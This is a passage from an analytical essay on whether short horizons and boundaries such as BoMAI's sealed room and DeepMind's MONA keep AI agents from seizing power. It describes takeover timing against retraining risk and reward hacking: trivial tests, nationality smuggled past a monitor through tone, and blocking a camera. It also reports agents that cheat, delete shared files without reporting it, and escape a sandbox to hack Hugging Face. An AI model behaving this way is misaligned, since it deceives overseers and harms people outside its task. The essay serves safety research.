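A goal that can be fully met changes the result for a single seizure much more. Suppose an agent translates 10 pages an hour and has ten hours. A break-in would take five hours and have a 50% chance of multiplying its speed by 20. If the supply of pages is unlimited, honest work yields 100 pages and the break-in yields 500 on average, so the agent breaks in.

Now suppose the client has only 100 pages. Honest work finishes all of them, while the break-in finishes them half the time, for an average of 50. The break-in becomes the better plan only if there are more than 200 pages. In general, if the goal is complete at N pages, seizing resources can never finish more than q × N pages on average. It is the better plan only when honest work would complete less than a fraction q of the goal. This condition does not depend on the multiplier m, so seizing a million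 computers gives no more advantage than seizing twenty.

A satiable goal protects people only if the agent can finish its task in time through honest work and seizing resources is risky. An agent that has 1,000 pages to translate in ten hours, and can't finish them that way, again has a reason to seize resources. If a seizure were 99% certain to succeed, the agent would do better by attempting it whenever honest work would finish less than 99% of the pages. A more capable agent is likely to seize resources faster and more reliably, so satiable goals may protect people less as agents improve.

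Finishing early creates another problem. If the client has only 60 pages, the agent finishes in six hours and has four left, so even a slow seizure takes no time away from the translation. Like the agent that rechecks its milk delivery, it has a reason to take extra computers if they would help it find a remaining mistake. It loses that reason if the client would throw the translation away after a failed attempt, unless the attempt is more likely to succeed than the translation is to be correct.

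### Costs the agent cares about

The argument so far has assumed that the agent has no objection to theft. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that arguments about AI takeover rely heavily on this assumption. Gallow's reason for not chasing a fortune was practical, since the attempt would take too long and might fail, but Thorstad gives a moral reason. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

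Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophic risk also needs agents that would pursue power as far as permanent control over humanity. Many people want more money, but few would rob a bank for it, and very few seek that kind of control. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish that AI agents would go that far.

When the model of a single seizure includes such a cost, the length of the horizon matters as well as the ratio s/T. Take a seizure that uses a tenth of the horizon, with q at 0.5 and m at 20. With a ten-hour horizon, the agent expects 90 hours' worth of output by seizing and 10 by working honestly, so it gains the equivalent of 80 hours of honest work. An aversion to theft worth 100 hours of work is enough to stop it. With a ten-year horizon, the gain is 80 years of honest work, and the same aversion would not stop it. A modest aversion can therefore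 be enough when the horizon is short. It has to be much stronger when resources can grow. In the growth model with a growth time of one hour, an agent with a ten-hour horizon gains the equivalent of about 8,100 hours of honest work.

However, moral scruples have to come from training, not from the deadline, and Thorstad is fairly optimistic that they can. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood the moral problem, but weaker evidence about what a capable agent would do with real opportunities and a deadline. Carlsmith had already argued in 2021 that the hard part is getting a system to pursue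 the intended objectives for their own sake, because a system can understand them perfectly well without doing so.

### Power at different discount factors

The two models assume a goal that more resources help achieve. Several theorems address how common such goals are. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) consider an agent that moves step by step among a finite number of states, each with a reward. They define the agent's power in a state as roughly the average reward it could earn from there across many possible reward functions. To test whether an action "tends" to be optimal, they shuffle a reward function's rewards among the states and count the shuffled versions for which the action is optimal.

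The results depend on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0, the agent picks the next state with the highest reward. If every state's reward comes from the same random distribution, the agent is no more likely to pick a state that leads to many others than a dead end.

Turner and colleagues prove that, for values of γ between 0 and 1, keeping more options open is optimal for at least as many shuffled versions of a reward function as giving them up. This holds even for very short effective horizons, but only if the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one, and real environments seldom meet that condition.

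The most widely applicable results are for γ = 1, where only the average reward over an unlimited future matters. In this case, agents tend to end up in the larger of two sets of states in which they could remain, so they tend to avoid shutdown, which is a single state with no way out. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies is stuck on the "game over" screen, whereas a player who survives can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive. The claim closest to resource seizure, that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when γ is close to 1, is a conjecture.

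The theorems thus give the strongest support for power-seeking in agents with long horizons, as defenders of short horizons would hope. But a step in these models has no fixed duration. At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, which could take one machine 100 days and another a tenth of a second, so the theorems cannot show that an hour is a short horizon.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends the approach to agents whose goals come from training. Many different goals would have produced the same behaviour during training, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent ends up with one of these at random. The agent then meets a situation unlike anything in training, where it can shut down or carry on. They prove that at least n/(n + 1) of these goals favour carrying on, where n is the number of states that the agent could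 reach and revisit often enough for the visits, after discounting, to be worth more than a single visit to the shutdown state. A higher discount factor makes n larger.

Greater speed can have the same effect as a longer horizon. If the agent can reach a state in d steps and then stay there, the state counts toward n when γ^(d−1) is greater than 1 − γ. A state two steps away counts when γ is above 0.5, and a state ten steps away counts when γ is above about 0.82. Suppose one state is one step away, eight are two steps away and 90 are ten steps away. At γ = 0.6, n is 9 and at least 90% of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. At γ = 0.9, n is 99 and the share is at least 99%. If a more capable agent could reach the 90 distant states in two steps, the share would be at least 99% at γ = 0.6 as well.

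Thorstad doubts that counting goals in this way predicts anything. One objection uses an imaginary environment called Dreamland, where a large network of harmless states replaces the shutdown state. The agent counts sheep in these states and can never leave them. By the logic of the theorems, most reward functions would then favour going to Dreamland, which would make the danger absurdly easy to solve. If a clever agent would instead see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour. Thorstad adds that a person who helps an old lady across the street didn't avoid robbing her by luck, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help.

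These objections weaken the claim that agents with unknown goals will probably seek power. They apply less to the two models, which do not depend on how many possible goals favor seeking power. If an agent's known goal is to translate as many pages as possible, stolen computers would help it, even if they would be useless for most other goals.

### When near-absolute power is within reach

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses a more general framework without step-by-step rewards. An agent faces a finite tree of choices and chance events, and cares only about the final outcome. One option gives the agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose an option that offers everything the alternative does and something more.

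Real choices are rarely so neat, because most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney also proves that no ranking of every possible situation by power could reliably predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly perfect mainly wants power to prevent the few bad ones, while an agent that likes only a few outcomes wants power to bring those about. The two may choose differently when offered the same options.

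The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can do no better, whatever its goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that such power would tempt most of these agents unless their prospects without it were already very good or the drawbacks of seeking it were very large. A translator with ten hours to work has very good prospects if it has only 40 pages to translate, but not if the supply of pages is endless.

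Tarsney's framework does not represent time, so a deadline matters only by limiting which outcomes the agent cares about. If an agent has ten hours to translate pages, near-absolute power gained in the second hour could still greatly change the number of pages translated, but the same power gained in the last second could not.

Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for anything close to absolute power and trying to gain it is risky. Tarsney leaves open how often an agent would seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would have serious consequences. For an agent with a deadline, the answer depends heavily on what it can attain in time.

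## The case that a horizon works only with a boundary on what the agent can reach

An agent's surroundings, as well as its abilities, determine how much it can attain before its deadline, and a designer can often change those surroundings. Defenders of a middle position therefore combine a short horizon with a boundary, such as a locked room or a limit on what a single action can do. The boundary keeps large resources out of reach before the deadline, and the horizon removes the agent's interest in anything later. Neither is enough alone, because an agent with a long horizon has a lasting reason to get past any boundary, and an agent with a short horizon but no boundary can take any resources it can get quickly.

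### An agent in a sealed room

Michael Cohen, who led the *Science* paper proposing a ban on long-term planners, had earlier helped develop a detailed design of this kind. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) introduced BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, and presented it as an exception to instrumental convergence. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives the fullest account.

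The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It can act only by printing a limited amount of text on a screen. The operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1. An episode consists of a fixed number of these exchanges, and the agent chooses its text to maximise the total reward for the current episode only. The operator is there to judge work such as a research proposal, not to guard the agent. For simple tasks, a program could give the rewards instead.

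The room has one door. When the operator presses the button to open it, the computer ends the episode before the door moves and gives zero reward for every remaining exchange. If an episode has 60 exchanges and the operator leaves after 20, the agent earns nothing for the other 40, so it has no reason to hurry the operator out. The next episode begins only when an operator returns and starts it, which locks the door again.

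The argument for safety is that the agent cares only about reward in the current episode and cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves. By then the episode is over and its rewards are fixed. Power in the outside world therefore comes too late to raise any reward the agent cares about, so any power it seeks is limited to the room.

This design answers the objection that a deadline does not slow a seizure. In the model of a single seizure, a more capable agent completes the seizure faster, until it fits within the horizon. BoMAI's horizon ends when the door opens, and the agent cannot affect anything outside until then. Even if the agent could take over every computer on Earth in one second, the takeover would finish after the horizon had ended.

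The room would not work without the episodes, because an agent that maximized reward over its whole lifetime would have an incentive to influence what the operator did after leaving. Help it arranged today could raise its reward next week.

### What the agent has to believe

Outside power must be useless to the agent, and the agent, which learns about the world from experience, must also believe that it is. Cohen and colleagues point out that the agent could form either of two beliefs about its reward. One is that its reward is the number the operator gives. The other is that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, which could change after the episode. Both beliefs fit everything the agent has seen as long as nobody has ever altered the memory. An agent with the second belief would have a reason to care about what happens after the door opens.

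The solution is to have the agent start with less weight on models of the world that need more memory to simulate what happens during an episode. Each candidate model is a program, and each extra unit of memory multiplies its initial weight by β (beta), a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Ten extra units divide the weight by about 1,000 if β is 0.5, and by ten billion if β is 0.1. A model in which the outside world is frozen until the door opens should need less memory during the episode than one that tracks outside events, so a small β favours the model with the frozen world.

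Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its rewards do not depend on anything the agent's current actions cause outside the room. They prove that the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on benign models approaches 1 as β approaches zero. The result does not give a number of episodes after which the agent is safe, and for any particular β there may be some chance that the agent never settles.

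Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument about the early period. The agent should soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially because a human mentor chooses its actions in some episodes and can demonstrate this. It should learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there.

The proof also assumes that an accurate model needs more memory if its rewards depend on outside events. Cohen and colleagues measured the width of the smallest neural network that performed well on each of ten simulated control tasks. Bigger tasks generally needed wider networks. A task described by three numbers needed a network 8 units wide, and one described by 24 numbers needed 1,600 units, but another task with 24 numbers needed only 400. They call this evidence preliminary. The experiment compares unrelated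 tasks, whereas the proof depends on comparing a room with the same room plus the world around it.

The proposal also depends on the room staying sealed and nobody tampering with the computer. The room would be a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio signals. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could easily afford it. The algorithm is the bigger obstacle. No computer could run it, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternative worlds. A practical system would have to approximate the algorithm, and somebody would have to show that the approximation was safe too.

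The operator takes the agent's advice into the outside world. The agent earns its reward by convincing the operator, whether or not its answer is correct. Cohen and colleagues think people can fix this fault by trial and error, for example by asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument that its earlier proposal will fail. They worry more that the agent might demand a high reward by threatening harm outside. They argue that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. Both solutions rely on a careful operator. An agent that is indifferent to the outside world has no reason to cause harm there, but it also has no reason to warn anyone that its advice has a dangerous side effect.

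### Optimising one step at a time

Most of the work people want from AI agents can't be done in a sealed room. For agents that have to act in the world, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues propose the single step as the boundary instead in *MONA* (2025). Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They distinguish single-step reward hacking, where one bad action earns a high reward, from multi-step reward hacking, where at least two actions have to work together. For example, an agent might disable a check in one step and exploit its absence in a later one. Seizing computers now to do more work later has the same structure.

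In ordinary training, an agent in state s learns to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected total of all later rewards

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It removes the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's judgement, so the agent learns to maximise

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out a long project, but it relies on the overseer's foresight and learns to take a preparatory step only if the overseer can see in advance why the step is useful.

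Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective gives the agent an incentive to control its immediate situation, reward and approval, but none to control any later state or reward. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

### Three experiments

Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In each, Farquhar and colleagues trained one copy in the ordinary way and another with MONA, using the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step could influence what the model learned to do in the first step.

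In the programming experiment, the model first wrote ten tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem, and the code earned reward for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards and wrote better code. The results come from ten training runs of each kind.

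In the second experiment, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one after reading only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The model with ordinary training learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The monitor detected little of this, and the average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the model's score fell sharply, which showed that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model did about as well as is possible without using nationality,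 and the same change did not affect its score.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, was a simple grid world with more steps. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should score only once. It can score twice if it first blocks the camera with a box. If, for example, the honest route takes 5 steps and the dishonest one takes 12, they earn 0.95 and 1.88 points respectively, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. Under MONA, the step that blocks the camera gets no credit for the second box, and an overseer who expects the agent to push in one box sees no use for the detour.

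As Farquhar and colleagues let the agent optimise over more steps, it gradually became more likely to block the camera. When they made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with very inaccurate approval, some horizons were long enough for the agent to do the task but too short for it to cheat by blocking the camera.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes the rates for ordinary training and for MONA with perfect approval from the DeepMind team's released data. It then tests a more realistic case, in which the approval comes from a model trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour.

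| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent never cheated, but in 88% of cases it didn't do the task either. Heath interprets this cautiously because the best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. An agent that has barely learned to push boxes has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating may reflect too little training. A broader survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), lists MONA as a method for dealing with multi-step deception by agents, but Heath's pilot doesn't show how well MONA works without a perfect overseer.

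The overseer also has to give approval without seeing how the agent's action turns out. In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval for each summary on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading it. Although the model was still optimising only one step at a time, it again learned to cheat, by writing summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy.

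### What one step can do

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming experiment, the model could cheat in the second step alone by writing code that recognised the test questions and returned the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can usually detect and prevent this more easily than cheating spread over several steps, but that is true only if each step is small enough for people to judge.

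A step ends when the agent gets a reward or a response from its surroundings, which may be long after it acts. For the translating agent, one step might be a sentence of translated text, which can do little harm. But if a step can be a program that runs unattended for five hours, the entire break-in can happen in one step. The agent then never has to give up reward in one step for the sake of another, and only the overseer's judgement of the program can prevent the break-in.

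Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise keeping steps safely smaller than any in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. They add that this may be a severe limit for a strongly superhuman system, and that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be. As with a deadline, a step that is safe for one system may be large enough for a more capable one to seize something important.

Farquhar and colleagues also state that their method comes with no guarantee. An agent that looks a few steps ahead may stumble into a position from which it can easily finish a longer cheat. A model may also have acquired long-term aims elsewhere in training, and removing the incentive from one stage does not remove those aims.

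### Ways for influence to outlast the horizon

A boundary also has to deal with the ways in which an agent with a short horizon can serve long-term ends.

One is trade, as when the laundry robot gets help in return for a stolen password. The agent needs a partner it can contact, and it has to receive the help before the deadline. It is also a poor supplier of anything long-lasting, because it does not care whether a program it leaves behind still works tomorrow. A sensible partner would accept only what it can check in time, so a password is easier to trade than a lasting scheme to gain power. A boundary that blocks messages prevents both trades, and BoMAI's only possible partner is locked in with it.

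The agent could also write a helper program that keeps running past its horizon. It has no reason to give the helper a deadline, and will write an open-ended program if that is quicker. But it gains nothing from the helper's long life, so a small penalty can change its choice. A designer who rewards the agent for shutting down could count every helper as part of the agent, but the agent would then have an incentive to make sure every helper had stopped, which could give it a new reason to seek control. It may be better to give the agent a fixed set of computers that cannot start programs elsewhere, and have people wipe them after each run.

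A system with a short planning horizon can also pick up long-term aims by imitating people who plan for the long term. The defence is that an accurate imitator's actions are only about as extreme as those of the people it copies, so developers can choose cautious people to imitate and have someone review each plan before anyone acts on it.

That defence may fail if the system gains more opportunities over time. The researcher Sam Marks described such a case to Edelman in *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*. Marks imagined a system that learns to write profitable long-term plans by copying human planners. Its goal is to minimise a number in the computer's memory that recorded its prediction error during training, and that goal covers only the current episode. As long as it cannot change the number directly, its best option is to write good plans. It does not scheme to gain control, because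 control would come only after the episode ends. But people carry out its plans, and over time it may gain more computers and more access. If it can one day seize its own machines and change the number within a single episode, it will do so.

Edelman thought this system was closer to a long-term agent and asked why it would not prepare a takeover if it could predict that one would be useful. Marks answered that preparing would not raise the current episode's score. If Marks is right, the short horizon keeps the system from preparing a takeover, but the boundary still has to keep it from having the opportunity for one. People would therefore need to reassess the danger every time they gave the system more access.

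Short-lived agents can also form a chain, each taking over the files, passwords and half-finished work of the one before. Even if each agent has a one-hour horizon, the chain can go on for months. The reply is that an agent will help its successor only if this also serves its own goal. In the loan experiment with the frozen copy, the model learned to cooperate with a later decision-maker as soon as its own reward depended on what that decision-maker did. Cutting the link between an agent's reward and the later result helps, while shortening each agent's run would not have.

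People can also break a chain by deciding at each restart whether to continue and what to pass on. In one proposed arrangement, human operators decide this for a main agent that runs for several days, and the main agent decides it for many assistants with much shorter time limits. This saves the operators a lot of work, but an AI system then makes most of the restart decisions.

### When training lengthens the horizon

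A short planning horizon may lengthen. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses "episode" to mean roughly the span over which training actively pushes a model to optimise, which can differ from what developers call an episode. He thinks training on shorter tasks may reduce the risk that a model behaves well only to gain power later. He also warns that a model that cares only about reward in the current episode might still attempt a takeover to get it, especially if the episode is long.

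Barak and Edelman expect developers to train powerful AI systems on short-term objectives. In a reply to them, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described how developers might unintentionally lengthen a system's planning horizon.

Suppose a company trains an AI system to write software. It could reward work that its engineers judge to be good, or it could run the software and reward good results. Christiano expects the second method to work better, so competition will favour it. But a system trained this way can also earn reward by making the results look good, for example by altering logs or suppressing user complaints. Weeks later, the company discovers some of this tampering, labels those cases as bad behaviour, and trains the system on them.

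The retraining might teach the system not to tamper, or it might teach the system to care whether anyone will ever find out, which requires a longer horizon. Either change would stop the tampering the company had found, so the company could not easily tell which had happened. In the second case, the system would still tamper if it expected never to be caught, and it could make sure of that by taking control from the people who might catch it.

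Christiano illustrates the selection with a mixed group in which 95% of systems have short-term goals and 5% have long-term ones. The short-term systems take every opportunity to tamper, while the long-term ones hold back. If each round of late discoveries removed half of the short-term systems, the long-term systems would make up about 63% of the group after five rounds. This calculation is only an illustration, since training adjusts one model in small steps rather than selecting from a group. Christiano's own estimate, which he called a wild guess, was a 40% chance that tampering becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the same methods.

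Edelman's main objection was that companies would have to ignore the danger Christiano describes. He thought this unlikely unless AI systems hid their tampering so well that the damage appeared only after people had permanently lost control. He also expected that much of the harm from a misaligned system would fall on the company using it, as it does with a dishonest employee, so the company would have good reason to deal with the problem.

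In the exchange recorded by benedelman, Christiano agreed that tampering would probably hurt profits, but he saw this as part of the problem. A company can quickly train away any fault common enough to affect its profits, and this training may lengthen the model's horizon. He expected people to agree that the risk was possible but disagree about its size, while competitors pressed ahead. He also thought experiments could probably show whether a model had stopped tampering or had only learned to avoid detection.

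Developers can use late discoveries to repair the logs and close the opportunity, which strengthens the boundary. If they train the model on those discoveries instead, they reward it for considering events weeks ahead. MONA's rule that approval must not depend on outcomes rules this out, but a company that follows it gives up some of its best information about whether its software works.

### The price in usefulness

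A boundary excludes useful actions along with harmful ones. BoMAI, for example, could propose a cancer treatment, but people would have to test it. Tasks that need broad access to the world are harder still, because the access and time an agent needs for a very large task would often also let it seize resources on a very large scale.

The 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol illustrates MONA's drawback. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, preferring closer monitoring.

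The drawbacks are not always large. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that perfectly optimises the MONA objective does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly reflects how the expert would continue. In the programming experiment, MONA even produced better software, because the reward it gave up came from cheating. Overseers need to give approval only during training, so they can take their time and use research teams or prediction markets.

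It is less clear whether companies would accept the disadvantage, because rewarding the final result lets developers train agents without explaining why each step is good. If long-horizon systems were even slightly more useful, say by as much as 50% more computing power would make them, most companies might choose them unless regulators or customers insisted on short-horizon ones.

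## Whether a short deadline makes an agent more reckless

Even if companies accepted that loss of usefulness, critics argue, a deadline would leave fast plans as forceful as before. A stronger objection is that shortening an agent's horizon can make it more aggressive. An agent whose goal ends at time T gives no weight to retaliation, lost trust or lasting damage after T. It also gains nothing by waiting for a safer opportunity that would come after T.

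### Costs that arrive after the deadline

Suppose the agent that can translate 10 pages an hour honestly instead spends half an hour breaking into other machines, then translates 100 pages an hour. If the machines' owners discover the theft 24 hours after the agent starts, and the client then ends the contract, the agent will have translated 2,350 pages. Honest work would take 235 hours, or almost ten days, to produce as many.

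The agent therefore breaks in if its horizon is between about 33 minutes and almost ten days. A shorter horizon leaves it no time to benefit, and with a longer one it would lose more from the end of the contract than it gained from the machines. Cutting the horizon from a month to a day would make this agent break in, but if the horizon were cut again to 20 minutes, it would go back to being honest.

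A shorter horizon thus increases aggression when the gains from an act arrive before its costs. The gains from hacking and fraud often come first, because people need time to notice, find the culprit and respond. Faster detection narrows the range of horizons at which the agent would break in. If the owners noticed after one hour, the agent would finish only 50 pages, and the range would run from 33 minutes to five hours.

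An agent with a fixed deadline can also change its behaviour as the deadline approaches. Suppose the agent has a single chance to cheat, which would gain it five pages at once but lose it one page in every later step because the client would trust it less. The agent refuses if more than five steps remain but cheats if fewer do. Its good record before cheating would have given overseers no warning. An agent that discounts future rewards and has no deadline behaves the same way throughout. It refuses whenever γ is above 5/6, which corresponds to an effective horizon of six steps.

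### Losses the agent never has to bear

An agent with a deadline avoids any losses that come after it, and bankruptcy can similarly limit how much an agent loses. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that stop when their budget runs out. Each round, the agent's action produces a reward or loss that changes its budget. If the budget reaches zero, the agent earns nothing more, but it never bears the part of the loss that exceeded its budget. This is limited liability, as when the owners of a bankrupt company lose their investment but do not have to pay its remaining debts.

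The paper's example is an AI assistant that tries to maximise a user's satisfaction. Its budget is the satisfaction it has built up so far, and the user leaves if this reaches zero. A satisfied reaction adds 10 points, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20, and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100.

| Action | Possible reactions | Ordinary expected reward | Expected reward with a budget of 10 and one round left |
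|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Give a very detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The very detailed answer normally scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. With a budget of 10, the agent can lose at most 10 points, so the same answer scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. In the last round, the agent therefore picks this answer despite its 5% chance of disaster, and it would do so with any budget below 50.

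The agent takes the risk in the last round because its losses are capped and it has no later rounds to protect. If it had to bear its losses in full, it would give the moderate answer even then. By contrast, an agent with many rounds ahead would lose them if the user left. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent with a small budget prefers actions that keep it running when its horizon is long, and risky actions when little time remains. With a large enough budget, this effect disappears, and the agent picks the action with the highest ordinary expected reward.

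Caution may be the better strategy only when the horizon is very long. In the paper's computed solutions, the agent gives up the risky action only once the horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. An agent that starts with 10 points would need 11 neutral reactions before it could survive a moderate answer that went wrong. Unless many rounds remain, it loses more by using 11 of them on cautious questions than by taking a 5% risk of losing the rest.

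Harsher penalties do not help, because an agent with a budget of 10 points can lose only 10, even if the penalty for a very dissatisfied reaction is 10,000. The designer has to make a safe action more attractive instead, in this case by adding more than 8 points to the score for a neutral reaction. The other remedy Jarne Ornia and colleagues discuss is to lengthen the agent's horizon, whereas the safeguard shortens it.

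For an agent deterred only by shutdown, the budget corresponds to the reward that overseers can still take away. An honest AI translator with ten minutes left would lose fewer than two pages of work if someone switched it off. The threat of shutdown therefore weakens as a deadline approaches, and an agent with a very short horizon never has much reward to lose.

The paper also includes a small test on five older language models. A player starts with $1 and in each round chooses between a silver coin that pays $1 and a gold coin that is equally likely to win or lose $10. The game ends if the money runs out. Over three rounds, a player who starts with gold ends with $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for one who starts with silver. Over ten rounds, taking silver every time guarantees $11, while starting with gold yields about $10 on average.

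The three models that reason before answering all chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one. When told to answer quickly in the short game, they chose silver. The two models that don't reason first chose silver every time.

This pattern fits the theory, but Jarne Ornia and colleagues offer it only as a qualitative check. Gemini 2.5 Pro's switch to silver is also poor evidence that the longer horizon made it careful, because it calculated losses differently in the two games. In the short game, it counted a losing gold coin as costing only the money the player had. In the long game, it counted the full $10, which would have made silver the better choice in the short game too.

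### Whether an agent can afford to wait

Impatience also helps the people overseeing an agent. Hiding means giving up opportunities now in order to be trusted later. An agent with a ten-minute horizon has no reason to conceal a theft that people will discover tomorrow, or to wait until it is strong. Its overseers are therefore more likely to see clumsy attempts by weak systems before they face a capable one.

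Even an agent with long-term goals may be unable to wait. Further training might change its goals, or its developers might replace it with a newer model. It then has to weigh how much waiting would improve its chance of success against the risk of losing the opportunity.

Suppose an agent's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a month, and it loses nothing it values if an attempt fails. If there is a 10% risk each month that developers retrain or replace it, the agent does best to act when its chance of success reaches 9%. If the monthly risk is 2%, it does best to wait until 49%. A deadline resembles a replacement that is certain to happen on a known date, so the agent must act by then with whatever chance it has, or not at all.

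Some agents could have less reason to hurry. An agent might expect its successor to have similar goals, or find a way to protect its own goals during training. It might also do better by bargaining openly with people than by attempting a takeover, especially while it is much weaker than the rest of the world. An agent could also be good at predicting the world but bad at judging how its own goals will change, so some agents may act too early and others too late.

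Early attempts help people only if they fail visibly and do limited damage. Many weak attempts can also make at least one success likely. If 20 copies each make an independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

An agent with a short horizon still benefits from deceiving a monitor that could stop it before the deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A limited task is evidently not enough to make a model honest, although the test did not establish how far ahead the models were planning.

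### Power that outlasts its purpose

Carlsmith suggests that myopic agents are more likely to give up power once they are done with it. Whether this holds depends on the kind of power they have taken. Suppose an agent with a six-hour task locks its operators out of a server so that nobody can interrupt it. After six hours it has no reason to keep them out or to let them back in, so the lock stays in place until somebody removes it. But power that requires continual effort, such as repeated threats or payments, lapses when the agent stops.

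A short horizon rules out schemes that pay off only years later, but the agent may still take power that is useful immediately and happens to last. Designers can reduce this risk by making an agent's access expire unless a person renews it, so that control returns to people by default.

### How often current models take shortcuts

Developers already give AI agents many limited tasks, and several tests measure how often the agents take shortcuts or gain access that nobody gave them. These tests do not vary how far ahead the agents care about outcomes, so they cannot isolate the effect of the horizon.

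The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal describes the test in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) as 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The table combines figures from the tracker and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

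| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The models faced the same 25 scenarios, so task length cannot explain why one cheated nearly 80 times as often as another. How developers build and train a model evidently matters a great deal.

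Faisal describes a case in which an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This harmed people outside the task, who might not discover the loss until after the agent had finished. An agent with a short horizon would disregard such harm, but so would a careless agent with a long horizon.

A limited task can also lead to a real intrusion. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents got out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation.

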